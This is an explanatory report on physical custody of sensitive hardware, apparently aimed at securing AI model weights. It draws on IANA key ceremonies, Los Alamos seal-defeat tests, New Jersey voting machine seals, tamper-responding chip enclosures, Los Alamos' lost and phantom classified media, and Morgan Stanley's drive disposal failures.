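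IANA's early attempts to destroy modules were slow. Staff erased modules 1 and 2 in El Segundo in August 2016. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 32* (2018) has a separate script for destroying hardware. It told the administrator and a contractor to destroy each part "repeatedly", which drew some jokes on a mailing list for DNS operators. Duero (2018) replied for IANA in *Destroying HSMs* that only the administrator, an internal witness and the contractor would do the work, for the safety of everyone else in the room. They would mix the broken parts of both modules in one bag and take it back to ICANN.

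That was the plan six days before the ceremony. IANA's list of ceremonies records only a "destruction test" of module 1 that day, and dates the destruction of both modules to August 2019. By then, the erased modules had been due for destruction for three years. Module 5W entered service at the same ceremony.

By 2026 destroying modules had become routine. Ceremony 62 listed the destruction of modules 5W and 6W as an objective alongside the quarterly signing. IANA published the annotated script, footage from three cameras and a certificate of destruction for the modules' "critical components". The certificate improves on the arrangement Duero described, which ended with ICANN keeping a bag of fragments.

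The Ceremony 61 certificates for modules 5E and 6E in Culpeper have file names dated the day after the ceremony. Perhaps someone did only the paperwork the next morning. But if they also destroyed the critical components that day, the ceremony footage wouldn't show it, and the components would have needed their own custody record overnight. Erasing the modules first makes any such gap less serious. IANA still has newer Keypers at both facilities, which ICANN plans to destroy in the second and third quarters of 2027.

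### What outsiders add

Two employees who handle a module together can collude to record a false bag number, initial each other's entries and alter the previous log to match. This would be harder at IANA because outsiders have copies of the old logs. IANA also publishes a draft script before each ceremony, so viewers can spot a missing or extra step. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites the public to watch the live broadcast and offers a few places to observe in person. The recordings also let people re-examine old bags if somebody later discovers a way to open that type without leaving traces.

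A module stays locked unless three crypto officers take part, and they must stay for as long as it is active, so they can stop a ceremony as well as watch it. An employee who wants to stop a ceremony might worry about his job, but a crypto officer can refuse without that worry. ICANN could look for more cooperative replacements, but replacing an officer requires another ceremony, and IANA lists the replacements publicly.

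Viewers can also check some of the software, because IANA publishes the signing computer's operating system and its hash. They can't check the inside of a module, so the ceremony would look normal even if somebody had altered the module's firmware before delivery. Publishing the footage doesn't guarantee that anyone studies it. Auditors do examine the system every year, and IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the KSK without an exception. That record is good evidence that staff follow the rules, but it doesn't prove that nobody has copied the key.

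A secret facility could copy most of what happens in the room without a public audience. It could script every removal from a safe, have a witness initial each step, compare the bag number with the previous record, film the maintenance, and keep the safe combinations from the people who can enter the room.

The outsiders are harder to replace, but the facility could give a key to a cleared person from another organization, such as a government inspector, and let that person keep a separate copy of the log. It could also send an outside body a hash of each log. The hash wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if the facility later changed the log.

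A company moving sensitive media or hardware cannot allow open attendance or publish its scripts, because they would show an attacker the layout, the staff and the routine. Publishing the schedule would also be dangerous. Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced Ceremony 62 more than four months in advance. IANA can do this safely because the keys in use never leave the building, but a company that announced a shipment of model weights that early would give thieves four months to plan an ambush.

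## How well tamper-evident seals and bags reveal opening

The bags at IANA's ceremonies and the tape on a courier's package are both tamper-evident seals. Appel (2011), in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, describes a seal as a device that isn't difficult to remove but should leave evidence of removal. A lock, by contrast, is supposed to delay a thief and may look no different after being picked.

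Some products combine a barrier with a seal. According to Entrust's *Physical Security*, part of the manual for a small hardware security module, hard epoxy resin covers the inner module to resist tampering. The resin would also show damage, but it is inside a closed case where nobody can see it. Entrust relies on a seal on the outside for evidence of tampering.

A seal can only reveal an opening after it happens. That is enough protection for a new cryptographic key, which the owner can discard if the seal shows tampering, but not for unencrypted model weights, because nobody can reliably get back every copy.

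### The main kinds of seal

Banks, customs offices and courier services all use seals, and there are thousands of commercial products. Most of those suitable for drives and servers belong to one of these types:

- Numbered bags. The plastic or the adhesive strip should show damage if someone opens the bag. A bag encloses the whole object, so it doesn't matter where the object's own screws and openings are.
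- Adhesive labels. A label goes across a joint, such as the one between a server's lid and its case, and should tear or show a printed warning if someone peels it. The surface matters. Appel notes that a tape that works on cardboard may lift easily from a steel cabinet.
- Bolt and cable seals. A metal pin or steel cable passes through the handles of a truck door or the hasp of a crate. These take a tool to remove, so they also cause some delay. They need holes in the right places, which a server case may not have.
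- Electronic seals. A circuit monitors the closure and can record when it opened. If a seal recorded an opening at 2:40 p.m., the custody log would show who had the drive at the time. The seal needs power for the whole trip.
- Random-pattern seals. The sender covers a joint or screw with something that never comes out the same way twice, such as glitter in clear lacquer, and photographs it. The receiver takes another photograph and compares the two. A forger would have to reproduce the position of every visible speck, which is much harder than copying a printed number.

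Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, argues that no seal is best and that every seal can be defeated. The right choice depends on factors such as the likely attackers, the container, the staff and their training. He also says that manufacturers, vendors and users tend to overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat.

### Tests at Los Alamos

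Roger Johnston led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which spent years trying to get past seals without detection, and later continued this work at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report that the team defeated all 94 seals it studied. The seals included passive and electronic designs from private companies and the US government, and most were in widespread use.

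According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997), four researchers made 132 successful entries, after which they either reclosed the seal or replaced it with a counterfeit. The seals ranged from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, extended the assessment to many more seals, and by 2006 the team had detailed results for 244 designs. These are the figures for one person using low-tech methods:

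| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the fastest attack on each seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to think of an attack that worked | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Over half of these seals had critical uses, and about 19% were used in nuclear safeguards, the checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material.

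More expensive seals were barely any better. The most expensive cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the time needed to defeat a seal (a correlation of 0.10). In the team's fitted line, each extra dollar added about a quarter of a second to that time. High-tech seals did little better than simple ones.

These times are for attackers who had already practiced, and the team often needed much longer to become proficient at an attack than to devise it. A thief attempting one for the first time at a loading dock would probably be slower and leave more traces, but the adversary in the SL5 Standard can buy the same seals and practice for months. The tests are also about two decades old, so they don't cover later designs.

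The results are less informative about inspection. The team counted a seal as defeated if it could get inside without detection, so by definition ordinary inspection would have caught none of the 132 successes. The count doesn't show how many attempts failed, or whether an unusually careful inspector would have noticed something.

One account suggests that people can miss the traces left by opening a seal. CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes Avi Rubin, a computer security expert who asked to experiment with the tamper tape on voting machines. He believed that with great effort and concentration he could tell tape that had been peeled off from tape that hadn't, but he didn't see the election judges taking that much care.

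### Six sets of seals in New Jersey

Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, was an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's paperless voting machines. The chips that counted the votes were behind a metal cover, and someone who reached them could replace one and rig later elections. The swap took less than seven minutes. Servers have a similar weakness because altered firmware can stay in a machine long after the person who installed it has left.

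Until 2008 the only seal was a plastic strap, which mainly protected the cartridge that held the votes. Pollworkers were supposed to cut it after the polls closed and write down its number. Only half of the 50 reports Appel examined from the February 2008 primary included a seal number. That November he and a team of observers watched five precincts close. About half of the precincts' workers didn't know what to do with the seals, and workers at two precincts left them on the floor. The workers had no list of the correct numbers, and their two hours of training didn't cover seal inspection. No county clerk refused to certify an election because of a missing number.

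After the plaintiffs' experts pointed out that the strap didn't protect the chips, the state added three more kinds of seal. Appel was an amateur, but he defeated all four. He defeated one in 50 seconds on his first attempt with a real machine. The state then replaced them with a new set, which the plaintiffs' experts also defeated.

By March 2009 the state planned to use six kinds of seal in nine places on every machine. Johnston testified that he had never seen more than three on one system, even for nuclear safeguards. He argued that so many seals would reduce security because inspectors couldn't concentrate on any one for long, and he then defeated them all in the courtroom.

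One of the new labels was hard to apply. When the state's director of elections demonstrated it, he ruined nine in a row before he found a usable one. The labels he finally applied had visible gaps in the adhesive, which an inspector could have mistaken for tampering.

In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a protocol for its seals and train the inspectors. The state missed the July deadline. In September it submitted a protocol without having chosen the seals, and the judge gave it ten more days.

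Appel doubts that even a good protocol would have protected these machines. Other researchers had shown ways to rig them without touching any sealed part. He thinks seals can work when they protect a container designed for sealing, for a limited time, against attackers with limited access, and when the organization has reasons to report anything suspicious.

A drive that crosses town in an afternoon in a purpose-built case comes much closer to this description than a voting machine in a church basement does, but a server that sits in a warehouse for two months does not. People at an AI company could also have little incentive to report problems, because the person who finds a damaged label may be the one who delays a launch.

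### What a seal protocol contains

A common reply to these results is that a seal's effectiveness depends on the protocol for using it. Johnston's definition of such a protocol, which Appel quotes, covers everything from choosing and buying seals to inspecting and destroying them. Appel lists eight conditions and thinks seals are likely to be ineffective if any is missing.

The reply explains much of what went wrong in New Jersey, where nobody reliably recorded or compared the numbers. It is a weaker answer to the Los Alamos results, because even inspectors who follow a protocol and look at every seal will pass one if the attacker has left no visible trace.

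For a company that ships drives, the protocol should cover at least the following:

The company should lock up its spare seals, count them and record who receives each numbered seal. It also needs a supplier that never repeats a number. Appel suspected from the numbers on one New Jersey county's seals that the manufacturer restarted its numbering with every batch.

The sender's record of seal or bag numbers should reach the receiver separately from the shipment. A packing list inside the case is little use for checking the seal, since anyone who opens the case can replace the list. The record also has to identify the object inside, as IANA's logs do by pairing a bag number with a module's serial number.

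Inspectors need training on each model of seal because seals show tampering in different and sometimes subtle ways. They also have to know what normal wear and manufacturing defects look like. Appel says that a good inspection of an adhesive label includes removing it, because a label that someone has already peeled may stick less firmly. An inspector who only glances at the label on the loading dock would miss that. The company could test its inspectors by opening a few seals itself and mixing them into an ordinary batch.

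**Reference photographs.** A close-up of the seal at departure shows the receiver which scratches and bubbles were already there. Photographs are essential for seals with random patterns, which have no number to check. The photographer should use the same angle and lighting each time and send the image through a channel the courier can't tamper with.

The company should have a rule for suspect seals, because without one a tired receiver who notices a wrinkle will probably decide it is nothing. The rule should name someone other than the courier or the receiver to make the decision. Until that person decides, staff should keep the seal and leave the drive isolated and disconnected. Appel points out that someone could cut the seals on voting machines just to cast doubt on an election. An attacker could delay a hardware shipment in the same way, so the company should plan how to replace the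 hardware, or it will be under pressure to accept a suspect drive.

Who inspects the seals also matters. Appel (2011) argues in *Why seals can't secure elections* that election officials have a conflict of interest because the votes they guard may remove their own government from office. He proposes training outside witnesses to detect tampering with the particular seals in use, though he knew of nobody who had tried it. People who watch IANA's ceremonies would likewise need to know the model of bag and see it up close to judge whether someone had opened it.

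### The arithmetic of inspection

Suppose that inspectors examine 80% of seals and notice 50% of the tampering on those they examine. They catch 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% of all tampering, and the other 60% passes unseen. If e is the share they examine and n is the share they notice, the share that passes unseen is

1 − e × n

| Seals examined | Tampering noticed on those seals | Tampering that passes unseen |
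|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% |

These inputs are again illustrative. In the first row's situation, the company would gain more from better training or better seals than from examining the remaining 20% of seals. This assumes that an attacker can't predict which seals the inspectors will skip. If the night shift never checks seals, an attacker who knows this will tamper with the drives that arrive at night, and the inspectors will catch none of it. A company that can't examine every seal should therefore choose at random which ones to examine.

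An attacker who needs to open several shipments is more likely to be caught, though someone who wants to copy model weights may need to open only one. If each opening has a 60% chance of escaping notice, five in a row will all escape notice about 8% of the time. This assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If the attacker has found a way to open that model of seal without leaving visible traces, the inspectors will miss all five.

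False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose one of 1,000 shipments has been opened, and inspectors wrongly suspect 2% of the intact seals they examine. If they examine 80% of the shipments, they will raise about 16 false alarms and an average of 0.4 real ones. After 40 harmless wrinkles for every real opening, staff won't take the next wrinkle very seriously. This is why the gaps in New Jersey's labels mattered even before anyone attacked them.

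### Seals that lose a secret

With a conventional seal, an attacker has until the next inspection to repair or hide the damage. Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to avoid this with four designs called *Anti-Evidence Seals*. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret when someone closes it and erases the secret as soon as it detects an opening. On arrival, the receiver checks whether the seal still has the right secret. To hide an opening, the attacker would have to restore information he never had, which is harder than repairing plastic. The laboratory claims that the designs avoid the fundamental vulnerabilities of conventional seals, but this is the inventors' own assessment.

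Recent proposals for AI chips use a similar idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests enclosures that would help AI developers prove to regulators or other countries how they use their chips. The enclosures could also help protect model weights.

One option is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from small random differences in a piece of hardware, such as a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. If somebody cuts through the wall, the mesh's measurements change and the chip can no longer produce the key. Without the key, the chip can't decrypt important data or provide attestation, the cryptographic proof of its identity and firmware. The PUF doesn't need a battery, and it works like a random-pattern seal that is checked by the chip instead of a person.

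This approach may be too slow for some attacks, because producing the key might take seconds and stopping them requires a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider tamper-responding enclosures, which continuously monitor the mesh and other sensors. Like IANA's older modules, these would need constant power, including during transport, and would erase their secrets if they detected an attack.

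*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection system would be separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify how a developer has used its chips, since tampering with many devices would be hard to hide. That argument doesn't apply to model weights, because a thief may only need to get into one server. For confidential data, they recommend erasing everything and making sure the owner finds out. Each device could regularly send an "all OK" signal, and staff would investigate any that stopped.

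### What has worked so far

The closest working products are small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale with the highest US certification for physical security when they wrote their report, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

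Scaling these enclosures up to AI hardware is difficult because of heat. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry the heat out through the secure boundary without giving an attacker a way in. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build than one around each chip, but with more chips inside, it is more likely that one will fail and somebody will want to open the enclosure for repairs. Including spare chips would reduce the need to open it. A false alarm from an oversensitive sensor could destroy a working accelerator.

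*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat et al., 2021) describes a system that sends radio waves through the inside of an enclosure and looks for changes in how they spread. To simulate attacks, a robot inserted needles into the enclosure. In an idealized enclosure, the system detected needles less than a millimeter thick. In a ten-day experiment, it also detected probing inside a real 19-inch server, though not one for AI, despite the server's normal activity.

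Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), raises a more serious objection to the original design's assumption that attackers can't predict how their tampering will affect the signal. A determined attacker might build a copy of the enclosure and practice on it. The radio waves also have to reach every part of the enclosure, or an attacker could tamper where they don't reach.

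Enclosures for AI chips are at an earlier stage. In a recruitment post, jonathan h claimed that the products his company, TamperSec, was developing prevent changes to AI chips at the nanometer scale. The post gave no test results, and the company was still hiring engineers to design and prototype the hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) think that using tamper-proof chips to enforce rules on AI faces major technical challenges and serious tradeoffs.

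Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), consider tamper-evident chips highly feasible within one to five years, in a category that includes seals, special packaging, video surveillance and possibly remote attestation. The simpler measures could be ready sooner. Data centers already have cameras, and a company can put numbered seals on its servers today, but it would still have to train people to inspect the seals.

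## Los Alamos and the drives that the records could not account for

Seals and couriers protect a drive in transit, but classified drives spend most of their time in a vault. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, had two custody failures in four years that didn't involve a shipment. In 2000, two hard drives left a vault without anybody recording it. In 2004, the laboratory searched for two computer disks that were listed in its records but had never existed.

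### The drives behind the photocopier

The hard drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), whose members stand ready to fly anywhere in the world to find and disable a nuclear device. The drives held information that could help an enemy develop a nuclear weapon. After they disappeared, the energy secretary asked two former members of Congress to review the case. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), describes the drives as the size of a deck of cards and used in the team's laptops.

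According to *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), the record of a House Committee on Commerce hearing that July, 26 people had unrestricted access to the vault and could remove the drives without writing anything down. About half of them, including the vault's custodian, weren't on the NEST team and had no need for the information. The laboratory hadn't changed the combination since 1996, although the list of authorized people had changed, so people no longer on the list may still have been able to get in.

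Other sources gave higher counts. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that 83 people could enter, and Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000) reported that 28 people had unescorted access and 57 needed an escort. Since 26 and 57 add up to 83, the Los Angeles Times figure probably includes the people who needed an escort.

The Department of Energy's rules allowed much of this. Tom Bliley, who chaired the committee, said that the department had never required a record of who entered such vaults or removed data from them. Over the previous 12 years it had also dropped most of its basic requirements for tracking Secret documents, such as a unique number for each one. The drives were classified only as Secret because the documents on them were Secret. Baker and Hamilton thought that holding so many documents made the drives more dangerous than any single document,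 and that they should be protected accordingly.

The last full inventory was in January 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000). Officials initially said that staff had also counted the drives on 7 April, but the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos Lab Probe Focuses on 3 Scientists* (2000) cites a US official as saying that the drives were already missing by then. The FBI thought they had probably disappeared in March.

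On 7 May, team members went to move the drives to safety because of a wildfire and found that they weren't there. Department rules gave them eight hours to report this, but the laboratory's director didn't hear about it until 1 June. Some employees later defended the delay by arguing that the drives weren't really missing until 30 May, when staff established that nobody had taken them to another laboratory for an exercise. Management rejected this argument. A sign-out sheet could have shown on 7 May whether anyone had taken the drives for an exercise.

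The drives turned up on 16 June behind a photocopier in a room near the vault. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that searchers had already searched that room repeatedly, and that one official suspected someone had been too scared to come forward and had dropped the drives there. A few days later the newspaper reported that the FBI was focusing on three scientists who appeared to have worked together.

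In September, Baker and Hamilton still had no proof of how the drives had left the vault or what had happened to them while they were missing. The Department of Energy and the FBI didn't believe espionage was involved, but the director acknowledged that a team member could have copied the drives somewhere else, a possibility that their reappearance couldn't rule out.

The investigation discouraged people from talking. Some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers, and one told Baker and Hamilton to offer an amnesty if they wanted the truth. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the laboratory's "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report a mistake without fearing undue punishment. This matters for custody because the first person to notice a missing drive may also be the one who misplaced it.

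### The disks that nobody made

By late 2003, Los Alamos had more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable electronic media, such as disks and hard drives. Reports of missing items led the laboratory to take an inventory and cut the total to about 35,000, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. Staff moved the data to secure networks and destroyed the media.

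The records were still unreliable. In March 2004 the laboratory found that staff had destroyed a disk without the proper paperwork. In May, employees couldn't find a storage device that was due for destruction. *Lab says missing classified data no threat to security* (Benke, 2004) quotes a spokesman who said this was "not a major event".

The response was very different after an inventory on 7 July failed to find two classified disks. On 15 July the director halted all work with classified removable media. A laser had partially blinded a student on 14 July, and on 16 July the director suspended almost all other work at the laboratory. A week later the Department of Energy ordered all its sites to stop work involving their most sensitive removable media until they had counted the media.

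Investigators eventually found that employees had entered inventory numbers for two disks that never existed. This could happen if someone registers a batch of labels in advance and doesn't use them all. According to GAO, the employees responsible later falsified inventory records to hide the error. *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, an agency story carried by SecurityInfoWatch, reports the laboratory director as saying that someone had signed an inventory sheet for an inventory that nobody had taken. The laboratory fired two people.

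The false sheet did more harm than the original mistake. Anyone who relied on it would think a colleague had recently seen both disks, so their absence looked like a loss or a theft. The laboratory said that without the sheet, it might have solved the mystery quickly.

Reports that the disks had never existed were circulating by mid-August, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The Department of Energy published the same conclusion the following January and said that the FBI had confirmed it, so establishing this publicly took more than six months. Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) quotes both findings.

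### What the search cost

The laboratory estimated that the suspension, known as a stand-down, cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the laboratory, gave an upper bound of $370 million.

The laboratory's and NNSA's estimates of the stand-down's cost differ partly because they counted partly resumed work differently. GAO gives the example of a unit with labor costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40% of its time on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all the unit's work resumed. NNSA also included far more of the laboratory's administrative and support costs. If the laboratory had included support for work that was still suspended, its estimate would have risen to about $155 million.

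GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time its staff spent on the stand-down. Both figures also leave out some later costs, such as fixing about 3,000 less urgent problems that reviewers had found.

The two false entries were only partly to blame for the cost. The director was also responding to the laser accident and a series of other safety problems, and GAO couldn't separate the cost of searching for the disks from the rest. Other Department of Energy sites reported spending $13.2 million on their own stand-downs, which covered only removable media. That money paid for some useful work, including inventories and training. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Inventory Reveals Accounting Discrepancy For Classified Media In Albuquerque Office* (2004), one of these inventories found a discrepancy involving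 three electronic copies of a classified document.

Most of the laboratory's delayed programs had caught up by the end of September 2005. SpaceWar reported that the University of California, which ran the laboratory, lost $5.8 million of its fee over the security lapses.

### What a second person could have caught

The two cases are opposite errors. In 2000 the drives were gone and nothing in the records revealed it. In 2004 nothing was gone and the records made it look as if something was. The laboratory's other problems add two more ways for records and objects to disagree:

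| What happened | In the records | In reality | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a drive without logging it | Present | Elsewhere | A count, or a witness at the vault |
| Someone registers a disk but never makes it | Present | Never existed | A count, plus evidence of whether anyone made it |
| Someone destroys a disk without paperwork | Present | Destroyed | A count, plus a witness to the destruction |
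| Someone copies data to an unregistered memory stick | Absent | Present | A search of people and rooms, or computer logs |

Two-person integrity would probably have prevented the 2000 loss if one scientist borrowed the drives and misplaced them. Nobody could have been alone in the vault, so at least one other person would have known who took them. If the three scientists were working together, a second member of the same team might not have helped. Ideally, the second person would be a vault custodian from outside the team. The vault would still need a log, because a witness might not remember in May what left in March.

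A second person at the vault would have made no difference in 2004, because nobody took anything out. The laboratory needed to check its labels against its disks. The person counting should pick up each disk and scan the label attached to it, instead of ticking off numbers on a list. A disk that doesn't exist can't be scanned, so the first count done this way would reveal the discrepancy. A second person can help only if they look at the disks too.

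An honest count would only have shown that two disks weren't there. To tell a false inventory entry from a theft, investigators also need to know whether the item ever existed. IANA's acceptance tests provide this evidence for its modules. A company could get similar evidence for its drives by registering each one only when two people have it in front of them.

The frequency of counts determines how long a loss can go unnoticed. If a drive is equally likely to disappear at any time, the average delay before the next count is half the interval between counts. That is 12 hours for daily counts, three and a half days for weekly counts and six months for annual counts, which were the minimum at Los Alamos. Only a witness or a reliable log can reveal that someone borrowed a drive and returned it between counts.

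### Fewer disks in fewer places

After the 2000 case, the energy secretary ordered better control over who entered and left classified vaults, including logs, and ordered encryption for some media. Baker and Hamilton also suggested using bar codes, adopting two-person rules and no longer sharing vaults between programs. If the missing drives had been encrypted and the key kept secure, their loss would have been much less alarming.

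Bart Stupak, a congressman from Michigan, complained that the bar-code system Los Alamos was planning would let it count its media but wouldn't show who had them. He pointed out that the public library in Menominee could already tell who had its books.

The reforms after 2004 went further. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) called for complete inventories and for specific people to be accountable for any future problems. Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 more pieces of media and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 central libraries, where a few security specialists controlled them and counted them daily. In February 2005, NNSA allowed weekly counts instead.

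The change to weekly counts is understandable, because each library held an average of 1,000 pieces and scanning them at ten seconds each would take almost three hours. Staff who have to do that every day may sign the sheet without counting, which is how the 2004 error went undetected.

Having fewer disks makes both kinds of error less likely. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong (a rate invented for illustration), an inventory of 80,000 pieces will contain about eight errors, and one of 20,000 will contain two. Each error could start another search. The laboratory planned to get below 5,000 pieces by expanding its classified network. This leaves fewer objects to lose or steal, but it puts more data within reach of anyone who breaks into the network. A company that moves model weights on drives, as the draft SL5 Standard proposes, will probably accumulate drives and need to retire them promptly.

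Later audits suggest that the reforms left serious gaps. Naming a custodian only works if somebody collects the media when that person leaves. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the subcommittee's chairman cited an audit in which 40% of a sample of 305 employees hadn't followed the laboratory's exit procedures. He said this left no assurance that anyone had accounted for their classified documents. Department of Energy inspectors also checked 96 employees with clearances who had left over a two-year period, and found that the department's database still listed 21 of them as cleared after they left, in one case for 567 days. These departures mostly predate the libraries, so they don't show whether the libraries worked.

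A more relevant case came in October 2006, when police on a drug raid found three memory sticks with 408 classified documents at the home of someone who had worked for a laboratory subcontractor, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Letter from POGO to DOE Secretary Bodman regarding unnecessary ongoing cybersecurity weaknesses*. The campaign group complained that Los Alamos still hadn't carried out its plan to stop using removable media. Daily counts of registered disks can't detect copies on an unregistered memory stick. Preventing such copies requires controls on the computers, such as blocking their ports.

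GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), an audit that Congress requested after the 2006 case, concluded that the laboratory still needed long-term strategies to improve its security. Other sites had these problems too. *Internal Controls over Accountable Classified Removable Electronic Media* (2009), a report on Oak Ridge National Laboratory by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, described breakdowns in the control of such media as a "continuous challenge" for the whole department.

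## Morgan Stanley's decommissioned data centers

Morgan Stanley, a US investment bank, paid a contractor to take away its old drives and destroy the data on them. The contractor sold the drives with the data still on them while the bank kept paying for the wiping, and some ended up in an online auction.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million in October 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million in September 2022. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) describes the failures briefly, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) traces the equipment from one company to the next.

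### What left the buildings

In 2016 Morgan Stanley emptied two data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. A moving company handled about 4,900 devices, many of which couldn't store data. The rest included 53 disk arrays, each of which spread data across many drives, about 1,000 in total. The moving company also took about 8,000 backup tapes from one of the sites.

In the summary at the start of its order, the SEC says the moving company sold all 4,900 devices. In the detailed findings, it says only that the company "handled" them, which is more plausible because some went to a legitimate recycler first.

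### From the moving company to an online auction

The moving company and the recycler had submitted a joint bid. Under the contract, signed in 2014, the recycler would wipe the devices and resell them, and Morgan Stanley would get 60 to 70% of the proceeds. But the bank formally approved only the moving company, and only for work without a subcontractor, even though it knew that the company did only moving and storage. Its approval records were therefore wrong before the move began, because they left out the recycler, the only one of the two companies that could wipe the drives.

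Customers who later sued the bank alleged that it had dropped IBM, its usual contractor for this work, to save about $100,000, according to *Morgan Stanley ‘ignored industry standards’ in data breach* (Staub, 2021). The bank disputed their allegations.

At first the arrangement worked. As the recycler collected, wiped and resold each device, it logged the device in a database that Morgan Stanley could monitor. But early in the project, the moving company stopped using the recycler.

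From this point, the bank's record of the equipment was no longer accurate. The recycler's database was no longer in use and its certificates stopped arriving, but the moving company kept billing for wiping and the bank kept paying.

The devices then went to a company that Morgan Stanley had never vetted. Paben (2022), in *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps*, uses court documents to identify the moving company as Triple Crown and the new buyer as AnythingIT. Triple Crown invited AnythingIT to bid in what it said was a Morgan Stanley auction, but there were no other bidders. AnythingIT could destroy data but was not asked to, and it understood that the drives were already clean. It sold them to a third company, KruseCom. According to the bank's court filing, described in Resource Recycling (2021), KruseCom destroyed some devices and sold others online.

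Morgan Stanley had several chances to notice. Anyone who logged in to the database would have seen that it was no longer in use. The bank apparently never asked for its share of the resale money. In March 2017 the bank learned of problems with the moving company's records. Two months later it lowered the company's risk rating from "Moderate" to "Low", and again recorded that no significant subcontractors were involved.

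On 25 October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley. He had bought some hard drives in an online auction and could read the bank's data on them. He suggested that the bank start getting "some kind of verification of data destruction" from its vendors.

Each sale in this chain could have been properly documented. AnythingIT gave the moving company a document accepting the devices, and the consultant presumably had a receipt. But the bank knew only the first company in the chain. Under a 2023 settlement with six states for $6.5 million, the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), Morgan Stanley must require its disposal vendors to impose the bank's security rules on their own subcontractors. That helps when a vendor discloses its subcontractors, but the moving company didn't, even though, according to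 the bank, its contract already required written consent for any subcontracting. A stronger rule would have the bank get records directly from whoever has the drives, and stop handing over equipment if the records stop arriving.

### What the certificates attested

A certificate of destruction is a statement by a disposal company that it has destroyed particular items. Morgan Stanley received, or could have looked up, five kinds of evidence about its equipment:

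| Evidence | Who produced it | What it attested | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The first recycler | The recycler had collected, wiped or resold a device | Whether the wiping had worked |
| Certificate of destruction | The first recycler, through the moving company | The recycler had destroyed the items it covered | Whether this was true, and what happened to everything else |
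| Certificate of indemnification | AnythingIT, through the moving company | AnythingIT had taken the devices and the risk of losing them | Whether anyone had wiped them |
| Invoice | The moving company | The bank owed money for collecting, shipping and wiping | Whether anyone had done the wiping |
| Email about the tapes | AnythingIT | It had sent a load of tapes for incineration in June 2016 | Whether these were the bank's tapes, and whether anyone had copied them first |

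The certificates of indemnification seem to have been accurate, but the moving company emailed them to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and the bank didn't review them. A quick read would have shown that they were on an unknown company's letterhead and didn't claim that anything had been destroyed. In court, the bank accused the moving company of fraud. AnythingIT told Resource Recycling that it had only bought used equipment and had never agreed to wipe or destroy anything, which fits the SEC's findings.

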